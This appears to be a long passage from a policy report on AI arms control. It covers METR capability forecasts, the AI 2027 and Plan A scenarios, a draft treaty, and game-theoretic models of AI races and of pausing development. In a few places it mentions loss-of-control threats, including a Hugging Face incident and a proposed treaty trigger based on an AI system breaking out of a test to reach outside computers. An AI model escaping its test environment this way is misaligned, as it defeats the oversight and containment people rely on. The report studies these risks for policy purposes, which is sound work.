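If a model finds no loopholes, officials might treat that as proof that none exist. Organisers could test the model's reliability by planting flaws in a set of drafts, much as Field Test 34 mixed fake bombs with real ones. They would count how many flaws the model found and how many harmless clauses it wrongly flagged, then give the same drafts to experienced treaty lawyers for comparison. The planted flaws should vary in difficulty, because a model that finds only the obvious ones would add little to a lawyer's work.

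Secrecy limits this use. A government may refuse to send a confidential draft to a company's servers, and a smaller model run on its own computers may miss more. Pozniak and Sania also warn that allies or ministries relying on the same model could all make the same mistake. If both delegations checked a treaty with the same system, they might both miss the same loophole.

Models could suggest moves for the human players in a wargame to choose from. Before the game, organisers could ask several models for ways to hide chips or delay an inspection, remove the impossible ones and give the rest to the team playing the violator. If that team used one successfully, the agreement's drafters would have a specific weakness to fix. The suggestions could include methods that no player would have thought of, though they would not show how often a government would cheat.

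### What would justify more trust

Anyone who wants to use models to compare treaty terms should first test each model on the exact rules of the game, including its ability to keep count over many turns. They should then reword the prompts, swap the labels and repeat the comparison with several models. If monthly inspections discouraged cheating better than yearly ones in every version, that would be a useful result, though still one about models. A ranking that reverses when "country B" becomes "China" reflects the wording of the prompt rather than the inspection schedule.

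The next step would be to have people play the same game and compare their responses to a suspicious inspection or a broken promise with the models' responses. Officials would be better subjects than students, but they too would be playing without real stakes, as in any wargame.

Forecasting would need tests against real disputes. Snow Globe can already draw on a database of 496 historical crises, but a model's training text probably describes how many of them ended, so the model could predict correctly from memory. Disguising the disputes, as Green did for his role-players, may not prevent this, because it is hard to tell whether a model has recognised one. A better test would use disputes that began after the model's training ended, and researchers would publish its predictions before the outcomes were known. Few such disputes would concern arms control or AI, so a reliable success rate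 for treaties could take many years to establish, by which time the model would be long obsolete.

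## What can scenarios predict about AI development?

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of treaty disputes, because developers release new systems every few months and outside groups test them. Forecasters can therefore extend past trends in the amount of compute in use, scores on standard tests and the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, and state a margin of error. Other parts of AI development have almost no record to extend. The loss of control at Hugging Face was limited, AI has not yet taken over AI research, and nobody knows how much a long lead in AI would help in a war. A written scenario has to combine all of this in one story, so a guess can look as reliable as a measured trend.

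### How fast is the trend?

The most widely used trend comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR collects tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures or estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A system's time horizon is the human working time of the tasks it completes successfully half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are rather than how long the system runs, and AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

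*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 320 minutes. It also calculated how long the time horizon of the best systems takes to double, and the result depended on the starting year. To extend a trend over 24 months, a forecaster divides 730 days by the doubling time. A doubling time of 89 days gives 8.2 doublings, which would multiply the time horizon by about 300 (2<sup>8.2</sup>).

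| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Growth over 24 months | Horizon after 24 months | Time until a horizon of one working month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold | 70 hours | 32 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold | 255 hours | 21 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 300-fold | 1,600 hours | 14.5 months |

Suppose two governments want inspectors in place before any AI system can do a month of human work, about 167 hours. They plan around the slow trend and schedule inspections to start in 24 months, which seems to leave eight months to spare. If progress follows the fast trend instead, the inspectors arrive more than nine months late.

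Writing the limit as a level of capability doesn't solve the problem. If the governments want to allow two more years of development and trust the slow trend, they will set the limit at 70 hours, but if the fast trend holds, developers will reach it in 11 months. If they trust the fast trend, they will set it at 1,600 hours, but if the slow trend holds, the treaty will restrict nobody for almost four and a half years.

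METR's margin of error does not cover this disagreement. For the trend since 2023, the doubling time could plausibly be anywhere from 107 to 161 days, which means 23-fold to 113-fold growth over two years. Both 89 and 196 days fall outside that range because it reflects chance in which tasks METR included, but not the choice of which years to count.

Both trends are open to doubt. The slow trend includes systems from 2019 that had little in common with today's. The fast, recent trend depends on few models and may partly reflect how quickly developers moved compute into reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. That shift has to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their compute. The recent trend is probably the better guide to the next few months, but it is a poor basis for a treaty meant to last ten years.

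### What the tests leave out

The measurements also change when METR changes its methods. The January update added and revised tasks, which raised the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 by 55% and shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Only five of the 31 longest tasks had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest.

In March, METR (2026) explained in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The correction did not close the gap between the trends. Using METR's results up to April, Dror Poleg gives a doubling time of about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

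A few tasks can change a result much more than the correction did. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the full set of tasks, but about 7 hours once METR removed those with public descriptions. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR suspects that the difference only reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

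Comparisons over short periods are even less reliable. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the error ranges for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially, although the newer model was obviously better. A treaty body that used this test to decide whether a rival had moved a few months ahead would often be wrong.

The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions, results that a computer can score and no need to work with other people. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve seeing and using a computer screen. A long horizon in software therefore doesn't show that a system could run a company or plan a military campaign.

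By May 2026, METR's tests could no longer reliably measure the best systems. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Every horizon forecast in the table is above 16 hours, so METR would need longer tasks before anyone could tell which trend was right.

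### Where the record runs out

Many forecasts of very fast progress assume that AI will speed up AI research, so each doubling would take less time than the one before. The table starts with a doubling time of 131 days and shows how much a small change in this assumption matters.

| Each doubling takes | Time for two doublings | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% less time than the last | 249 days | 2.3 years |
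| The same time | 262 days | 3.6 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 275 days | 5.7 years |

After two doublings, the steady path is only 13 days from each of the others, a gap far too small for METR's tests to detect. After ten, the fastest and slowest paths are more than three years apart. Forecasters therefore have to choose the most important number before they have the data to estimate it. METR found that changing a similar number in a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the Plan A scenario, can move the predicted arrival of the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

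Estimates of the chance of losing control rest on even less evidence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) list several in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave 10–25% for something going catastrophically wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the present race continues. These estimates are not all of the same outcome, and there are no past cases to check them against. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance is reason enough to act, so their proposal depends less on the exact figure.

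The size of a country's lead in AI is easier to estimate than the lead's value. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. But a scenario writer has to make up a value for that lead.

### AI 2027 and its record

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as its best guess about the future. *AI 2027* draws on trend extrapolation, wargames, expert feedback and Kokotajlo's earlier experience at OpenAI. In the story, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon produce superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Rodriguez and Cox say that the story ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and that it had millions of readers, including Vice President Vance.

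The authors later compared the scenario with real events. They first estimated that AI had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, then raised the estimate to about 75%. At those rates, events that the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after it was published, would happen after 32 to 37 months instead, between December 2027 and May 2028.

This is a good record for such a detailed forecast, although the authors graded their own work. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) also credits the scenario with predicting how quickly AI coding agents would spread in early 2026. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, co-wrote *AI 2027*, so his praise is not independent either.

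A larger problem is that the grade covers only the part of the scenario that can be checked so far, and a forecaster could have predicted most of that by extending trends. The scenario's most important claims are that AI will greatly accelerate its own development and that people will then lose control of it. A forecaster could be right about the pace of 2025 and wrong about both. Stretching the rest of the timetable by a third also assumes that the later, much faster stages will be late by the same proportion, and nothing in the record supports this.

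### A slower survey with a different target

AI researchers as a group have given much later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of people who had published at leading AI conferences. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2022 survey had put that date at 2060. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028.

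The forecasts differ by almost twenty years partly because they predict different things. The survey's definition covers every task, and an AI could automate AI research and still be worse than a good lawyer or diplomat. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the survey's date does not account for a war or other disaster that slows research. The survey also predates much of the progress behind Kokotajlo's estimate.

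Some disagreement remains, because Kokotajlo expects automated research to lead quickly to AI that is better at everything. If the researchers had shared both his date and that expectation, their forecast would have been much earlier than 2047. Neither side's forecasting record shows who is right. *AI 2027* was too fast, while the survey's forecast moved 13 years closer between one edition and the next, which suggests the researchers had been underestimating progress. A negotiator should also ask which milestone a treaty needs to anticipate. If the danger begins when AI can automate AI research, a forecast of when AI can do every task will overstate how much time is left.

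### Plan A as a recommendation

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the message as saying that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

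The agreement begins with chips. Only a few companies can design or make the most advanced ones, so the two governments order these companies to supply only licensed customers. The governments also trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, and move them to data centres that the other side can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten, the authors estimate that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips.

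All new training stops while the two sides negotiate the details, then resumes under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same time. Developers must publish their research methods but not their finished models, which a secret project could use. To discourage either side from leaving the deal, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, each country can seize or destroy the other's new computers.

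| Date in the story | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 2029 | The United States and China make the deal |
| Early 2030s | Training speeds up again under the shared ceiling |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at about the level of top human experts, and these systems work on AI safety |
| 2040 | Governments judge AI safe enough to go further, and superintelligence follows |

The authors expect waiting to become dangerous, so they did not choose a longer delay. Treaties break down, and Alexander notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and training methods also improve, so a secret project would need fewer chips each year. The authors calculate that a cheat who hid the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, the assumption with the weakest evidence.

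Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A's individual authors put the chance of adoption at 3–15%, and that their analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. If these figures are right, the chance that governments adopt the plan and keep it working for ten years, as the story requires, is between about 2% and 8%. By late July the authors' range for adoption was 5–20%, though this included anything similar to Plan A.

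### A draft that stops sooner

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty instead of writing a story about one. The institute has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The draft treaty and Plan A both rely on a deal between the United States and China, a count of the world's AI chips, and inspections that do not depend on trust. The two proposals differ on how far AI should advance and who should know how to build it.

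| | Plan A | Scher and colleagues' draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on development | A ceiling that rises to the level of top human experts | No training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and official approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Research | Developers publish their methods | States ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would weaken inspections |
| Duration | Superintelligence in 2040 | Until it is safe to continue, possibly decades |
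| Main response to violations | Destroy the new data centres | Sanctions and other pressure, then disruption of the forbidden project |

The limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many to train. They chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and they allow the parties to change the limit. People could keep using existing models.

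A low limit reduces the risk from a permitted system but is harder to enforce. In the earlier example, 30,000 hidden chips took 96 days to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> would take the same chips about a day, or 300 of them about three months, so inspectors would have to look for small rooms as well as large data centres.

A fixed limit also becomes weaker as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given result halves every year (an invented rate), then four years from now a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations will achieve what takes 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> today. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips.

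Plan A's open publication of methods helps safety researchers everywhere and lets outsiders spot dangerous work. But one reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that somebody will probably publish a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and controls on data centres would then fail. Another replied that secrecy has a similar problem, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew such a method, each could use it without the other noticing.

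The choice between a long halt and Plan A depends on facts that no scenario can establish. A long halt looks better if treaties last and more capable AI would not help much with safety research, while Plan A looks better if treaties tend to fail within a decade and such AI would help a lot. The authors include a shorter scenario about a long halt, and one of them said in the same discussion that it might be better than Plan A.

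### Can a story test a policy?

Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political conditions the policy needs. Plan A gives China access to research and time to catch up, which he thinks Washington would reject. A deal that kept America ahead would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspections do not solve this, because they help verify compliance with a deal without making it more attractive. He adds that, in the story, America can suddenly direct its companies as China does, and China can open itself to auditors as America might.

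Friedman also questions the data centres in Canada and Mongolia. Their vulnerability should discourage both sides from leaving the deal, but in a crisis it could tempt either to strike first. Kent and Thaler's nuclear calculations support his worry, since vulnerable weapons made a first strike attractive. A scenario in which nobody panics cannot test whether the deal would survive a false alarm.

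Alexander acknowledges that in the story the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries act in their own interests and try to cheat when it benefits them. The authors put a lot of work into explaining why China would agree. They think Beijing shares many of the fears about AI and is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. They call the plan plausible enough to aim for, and they consider a detailed goal useful even if governments are unlikely to choose it.

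Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, defends the unlikely events on other grounds, arguing that some unlikely things always happen, so a future without any would be even less likely. He is right, and the same point limits what any detailed story can predict. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has an 11% chance of coming true.

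Plan A is still useful for examining whether inspectors would find enough chips if the two governments agreed, and how long a cheat would need. Working through the years in order required specific answers, and readers can now dispute the 98.5% or the decade. The scenario is much weaker evidence that the governments would agree, or would continue to agree after an election. One reader of AI Futures Project's announcement, who admired the detail, noticed that Plan A never considers the American government taking over the AI companies. He suggested that it at least list its political assumptions. Other people could then change one assumption at a time and see whether the plan still worked.

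### Planning without a single forecast

Negotiators can draft a treaty without deciding which forecast is right. They can test the same terms in several possible futures and look for terms that do reasonably well in most of them. They can also tie the start of an obligation to an observable event instead of a date.

If governments want inspectors in place before AI can do a month of human work, and setting up the inspections takes six months, the treaty could require the parties to start preparing as soon as any system can do 40 hours of human work. On the fast trend, AI goes from 40 hours to 167, a month of work, in six months. The table compares this 40-hour trigger with a fixed start after 24 months.

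| Future | Inspections start after 24 months | Preparation starts at 40 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling every 89 days | 9.5 months late | On time |
| Doubling every 131 days | 3 months late | 3 months early |
| Doubling every 196 days | 8 months early | 7 months early |
| Progress stops at 30 hours | Inspectors have nothing to prevent | Inspections never start |
| A new system jumps from 20 hours to 200 after 12 months | 12 months late | 6 months late |

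The trigger is never worse in these scenarios, and its main drawback is usually a few months of inspections before they are needed. In the sudden jump, the drawback is delay, because preparation begins only after the danger has arrived. Governments can reduce that delay by preparing in advance. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for rapid growth in capability. If that cut the set-up time from six months to one, inspections would start one month after the jump.

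The trigger is only as reliable as the test used to measure the time horizon. If the true horizon might be twice the measured one, the parties should act when the measured horizon reaches 20 hours, not 40. METR's present tasks cannot reliably measure either length, so a treaty could not use this trigger until somebody built and timed longer tasks. Developers would also have a reason to keep their scores down, perhaps by withholding their best system. Since a handful of tasks changed the result for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, no single test should decide when an obligation begins.

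A treaty could combine several triggers, such as a test result, the discovery of undeclared chips, or an AI system breaking out of a test and reaching outside computers. The last trigger is especially useful where there is no trend to extrapolate. Nobody can forecast when a serious loss of control will happen, but governments can agree in advance what they will do after a small one. For example, both governments could stop training similar systems until a joint team has examined the cause. Drafters could test the wording on the Hugging Face attack by asking whether the clause would have applied, on what day, and who would have had to admit it.

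The scenarios need to differ in ways that matter to the treaty. Three scenarios that differ only in how fast AI advances would miss a cheap new training method, a change of government or a third country that refuses to join. Scenarios from different organisations can also be less independent than they look. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels consulted a group of outside experts for its AI scenarios, but also gathered feedback through contact with existing projects such as *AI 2027*. If several sets share an assumption because their writers talked to each other, a treaty that works in all of them has passed fewer independent tests than it seems. One remedy is to show the draft treaty to a sceptic of fast progress and a critic such as Friedman, then ask each to write a scenario that tests its weakest clause.

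## Under what conditions would an agreed AI pause hold?

Plan A requires two rival governments to keep a pause for about five years. Formal models can examine the conditions under which both would want to. In Gan's model, a pause holds as long as its benefit to each country is at least as great as the burden of the monitoring that deters cheating. In his main example, it holds for just under 19 months. The result depends heavily on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race. Earlier models of an AI race differ from one another on the same assumption.

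### Is a catastrophe worse than losing?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can build AI faster by cutting safety. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

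Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams, so at full enmity a team thinks a rival's success is exactly as bad as a disaster. For two teams whose capabilities each fall at random between 0 and 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
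| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full enmity (1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Half enmity (0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The risk is lowest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the risk too. With five teams at full enmity and no information about capabilities, the chance of disaster is 80%.

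This is a problem for arms control, because inspections reveal rivals' capabilities to each other. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds a narrower problem. Its model adds luck, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and a 98% chance if it is 20. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is stronger except in highly decisive races. Revealing capabilities is therefore most dangerous when a small lead is enough to win and the two countries turn out to be evenly matched.

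In both models, a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. In RAND's first model, from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), it can be. Two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building AGI first is worth 10 points and coming second is worth 2, and that a country accelerating alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 75%. Accelerating then gains it a quarter of the 8-point difference, or 2 points. But if either country accelerates, the added danger lowers the payoff for both.

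If that cost is below 2, each country accelerates whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 2, neither country wants to accelerate first, so keeping a normal pace becomes an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium too, because once one country has accelerated, the danger exists whatever the other does, and the other would only lower its own chance of being first by holding back.

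In a longer version, the countries receive a payoff from ordinary AI in each round until AGI arrives. Restraint can then be the better choice even if the added danger lowers the payoff by only 1, provided the normal pace yields enough extra per round. It has to yield only 0.11 more than accelerating if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but 1 more if the chance is 50%. Restraint is therefore easier while AGI still seems far away.

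RAND's second model, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic. It begins with a game in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of striking first all make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear once the model includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries. Since repeated play hurts restraint in this model but can help it in RAND's first, the fact that two governments will meet again is not by itself a reason for optimism.

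In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a catastrophe must be for self-interest to favour a pause. They assume that a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and a country that pauses has none. For two equal countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give the following results.

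| Harm of a catastrophe, as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely | What each country does |
| --- | --- |
| Below 1.6 | Races |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Pauses if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise races |
| Above 8.9 | Pauses whatever the other does |

If the loser still gets 30% of the benefit of a safe win, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. If one country is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it. There is some evidence that people behave this way, though it comes from an experiment in which nobody risked a real catastrophe. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's previous choices.

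Countries racing to develop AI have reason to hold back if a shared catastrophe would be sufficiently worse than losing. Governments act on how bad they believe each outcome would be, and Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from a catastrophe is rising. They cite open letters, American opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but it does not show that any government has passed a threshold in the table, and President Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation" suggests that his has not. Two of the paper's seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

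### How long a paused leader stays ahead

These models help explain why two governments might want a pause. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long a pause could last if either government could cheat in secret. In his example, country A leads and country B is six months behind. If A stops and B carries on, B needs 12 months instead of six to catch up, because much of its progress comes from learning what A has already done, a process Gan calls diffusion.

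A simplified version with invented units shows why. Suppose A is 100 points ahead, and B gains 16.6 points a month, 13.2 through diffusion and 3.4 through its own research. At that rate, B would close the gap in six months, but diffusion slows as the gap shrinks because B has less left to learn from A. After six months, B is still 31 points behind and gains only about 4 points a month through diffusion, so it needs another six months to catch up.

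In the full model, research also speeds up as AI improves, and diffusion accounts for 81% of B's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share, which Gan derived mainly from the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, both judgements by the AI Futures Project.

During a mutual pause, the gap stays the same, but B needs less time to close it the longer the pause lasts, because both countries keep adding chips. Under the model's assumptions, compute doubles every six months and quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so B's research capacity doubles every year. If B breaks out after 12 months, its own research is twice as fast as when the pause began, and it catches up in 8.61 months. After 24 months, it would need only 5.74. Catch-up time falls by only about half over those two years, even though research capacity quadruples, because diffusion does not speed up.

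### What each country gains from the pause

Gan calculates each country's payoff from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and full control of the technology is worth another 4. Each country gets half the control if both pause or both race. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

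| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both countries pause (*C*) | 90% × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the other does not respond (*T*) | 80% × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race (*R*) | 60% × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out (*S*) | 80% × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than the race. Of this, 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from lower costs. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, because it would then be better off racing.

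### The critical window

Monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating unprofitable. Gan measures it by *m*, the average number of times per month that inspectors would discover a breakout in progress. If a country has *w* months to respond, the chance that inspectors find nothing in that time is e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. An undetected breakout is worth 2.2 more than the race, while honest cooperation is worth 1.5 more. A breakout therefore does not pay if

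2.2 × e<sup>−*mw*</sup> ≤ 1.5

which means that *m* × *w* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring the countries need.

Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 times *m*. Since neither will spend more than 1.5, *m* cannot exceed 1.5/27, or 0.0556. At that rate, inspectors would take an average of 18 months to discover a breakout. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

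He assumes that A can restart as soon as it learns of a breakout, so its response window is B's whole catch-up time.

| Month of the pause | B's catch-up time | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Cost to each country | Gain left after paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
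| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

Catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. An outside observer might see no reason for the change, since A's lead has not changed since the first day.

### Why deterrence can hold when most breakouts would succeed

As in the simple version of the game, a breakout would have a 68% chance of success at the lowest level of monitoring that deters B. B is still deterred because it would lose 1.5 if the breakout failed, about twice the 0.7 it would gain if it succeeded. The 68% applies only if B cheats, which it has no reason to do with these payoffs.

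If A has underestimated how much B values control, B may still cheat, and would probably succeed. By Gan's formula, reducing the chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take about 0.19 discoveries a month and cost each country 5.2, more than three times the 1.5 that the pause is worth to it. Even if both spent the full 1.5, a breakout at the start would still succeed 51% of the time, and a later one more often. So in the main example, a voluntary agreement can give a government confidence in its rival's incentives, but no such agreement would let inspectors catch most breakouts in time.

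### Ways to make the pause last longer

Gan assumes that both countries have agreed to keep the pause for 36 months, and calculates how several changes would affect the last month in which both would support it.

| Change to the main example | Catch-up time needed | Last month of support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | Never supported |
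| A needs one month to restart | 7.89 months | 14.8 |
| A needs two months to restart | 8.89 months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 months | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 months | 10.9 |

Halving the cost of monitoring extends support the most, to month 31.8. By then, so little of the pause remains that B could not catch up before A's scheduled restart. Each extra month A would take to restart shortens support by about four months, so keeping staff and data centres ready to restart could be an important part of a pause.

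With matched safety research, B does as much safety research as A while both comply, and inspectors also verify this. This makes the pause safer but does not make a breakout or a race any safer. The value of the pause rises from 2.5 to about 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and each country will pay more for monitoring. The gain remains as long as the extra inspections raise the cost of monitoring by less than 27%.

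The direction of this effect is more reliable than its size, because the extra 6.6 months depend on how Gan applies his simulation result to the payoffs. In his simulation, matched research reduces the risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. He applies that proportion to the 10% risk that the payoffs are based on, which lowers it to 6.8%. If he had subtracted the same 0.7 percentage points instead, the gain would have been only about a month and a half.

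In the model, limiting the growth of compute could also help the pause last. If neither country added any, B's catch-up time would stay at 12 months and the pause could last much longer. But companies use the same chips to serve customers, so both countries would lose income and the pause would be worth less to them.

Slower diffusion would also help. Halving the rate of diffusion raises B's initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, so better security at A's laboratories would give A more time to respond. Plan A's requirement that developers publish their methods could have the opposite effect, unless open research also made monitoring much cheaper.

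### When the rivals are closer

In Gan's main example, country B starts far behind country A. If B had as much compute as A but was still six months behind in capability, it would catch up in 4.4 months. At the original monitoring cost, the two countries would never support a pause. At half that cost they could start one, because they would need only 3.45 months.

If the two countries are equal in capability, any secret progress immediately puts the cheat ahead, so the pause can work only if a small lead is not decisive. If a breakout becomes decisive once the cheat has made as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months, the countries support the pause until month 12.4. If six months of such progress is enough, they never support a pause.

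The leader can cheat too, and the main example assumes B has a fixed 12 months to respond. If growing compute also shortens that time, and 12 months of full-speed progress is again decisive, support ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

Support also depends on how a race would divide control. If A could expect 55% of the control instead of half, B would have less to gain from cooperating, and support would end at month 10.8. At 45%, support would last until month 25.7. Plan A's enforced tie could therefore help by giving China a larger stake and hurt by shortening the response window. Gan's model does not connect the two effects, so it cannot show which is stronger.

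### Changing the payoffs

The results below come from putting other values into Gan's formulas and estimating the dates from his catch-up times. They are not in his paper.

| Assumption | *C*, *T*, *R*, *S* | Chance of detection needed | Critical window | Support ends near |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main example | 2.5, 3.2, 1.0, 0.6 | 32% | 6.89 months | Month 19 |
| Control is worth 6 instead of 4 | 3.4, 4.8, 1.6, 0.6 | 44% | 8.63 months | Month 12 |
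| A lone breakout carries a 10% risk of catastrophe instead of 20% | 2.5, 3.7, 1.0, 0.7 | 44% | 10.6 months | Month 5 |
| Both changes | 3.4, 5.5, 1.6, 0.7 | 54% | 11.6 months | Month 1 |
| Control is worth 3 instead of 4 | 2.05, 2.4, 0.7, 0.6 | 21% | 4.6 months | Month 30 |

In the second row, an undetected breakout is worth 3.2 more than the race, and the pause is worth 1.8 more. The critical window is therefore ln(3.2/1.8) / (1.8/27) = 8.63 months. In the third row, these values are 2.7 and 1.5, so the window is ln(2.7/1.5) / (1.5/27) = 10.6 months.

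Both changes raise the required chance of detection to 44%, but the change in risk shortens the pause much more. When control is worth more, avoiding a catastrophe is also worth more, so each country will pay up to 1.8 for monitoring. A safer breakout makes cheating more attractive without making the pause more valuable. The 10% case is at the limit of what Gan allows, since he assumes that a lone breakout is at least slightly riskier than a pause. But a government could easily believe that its own secret programme would be careful, and that belief alone would remove most of the 19 months.

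Lowering the value of control helps only up to a point. When that value is 2, a breakout is worth no more than the pause, so neither country has a reason to cheat. Between 2 and about 2.7, cheating is slightly tempting, but a country that discovers a breakout would rather wait than join a dangerous race. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter its rival.

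Gan finds the same problem when he uses the risks from his own simulation, which are much higher than those behind the payoffs. A race then has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, A would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so its threat to respond is not believable. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, when a race is survivable enough, and by month 10.4 monitoring costs too much. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the start, but the pause is worth so little that support for it ends almost immediately.

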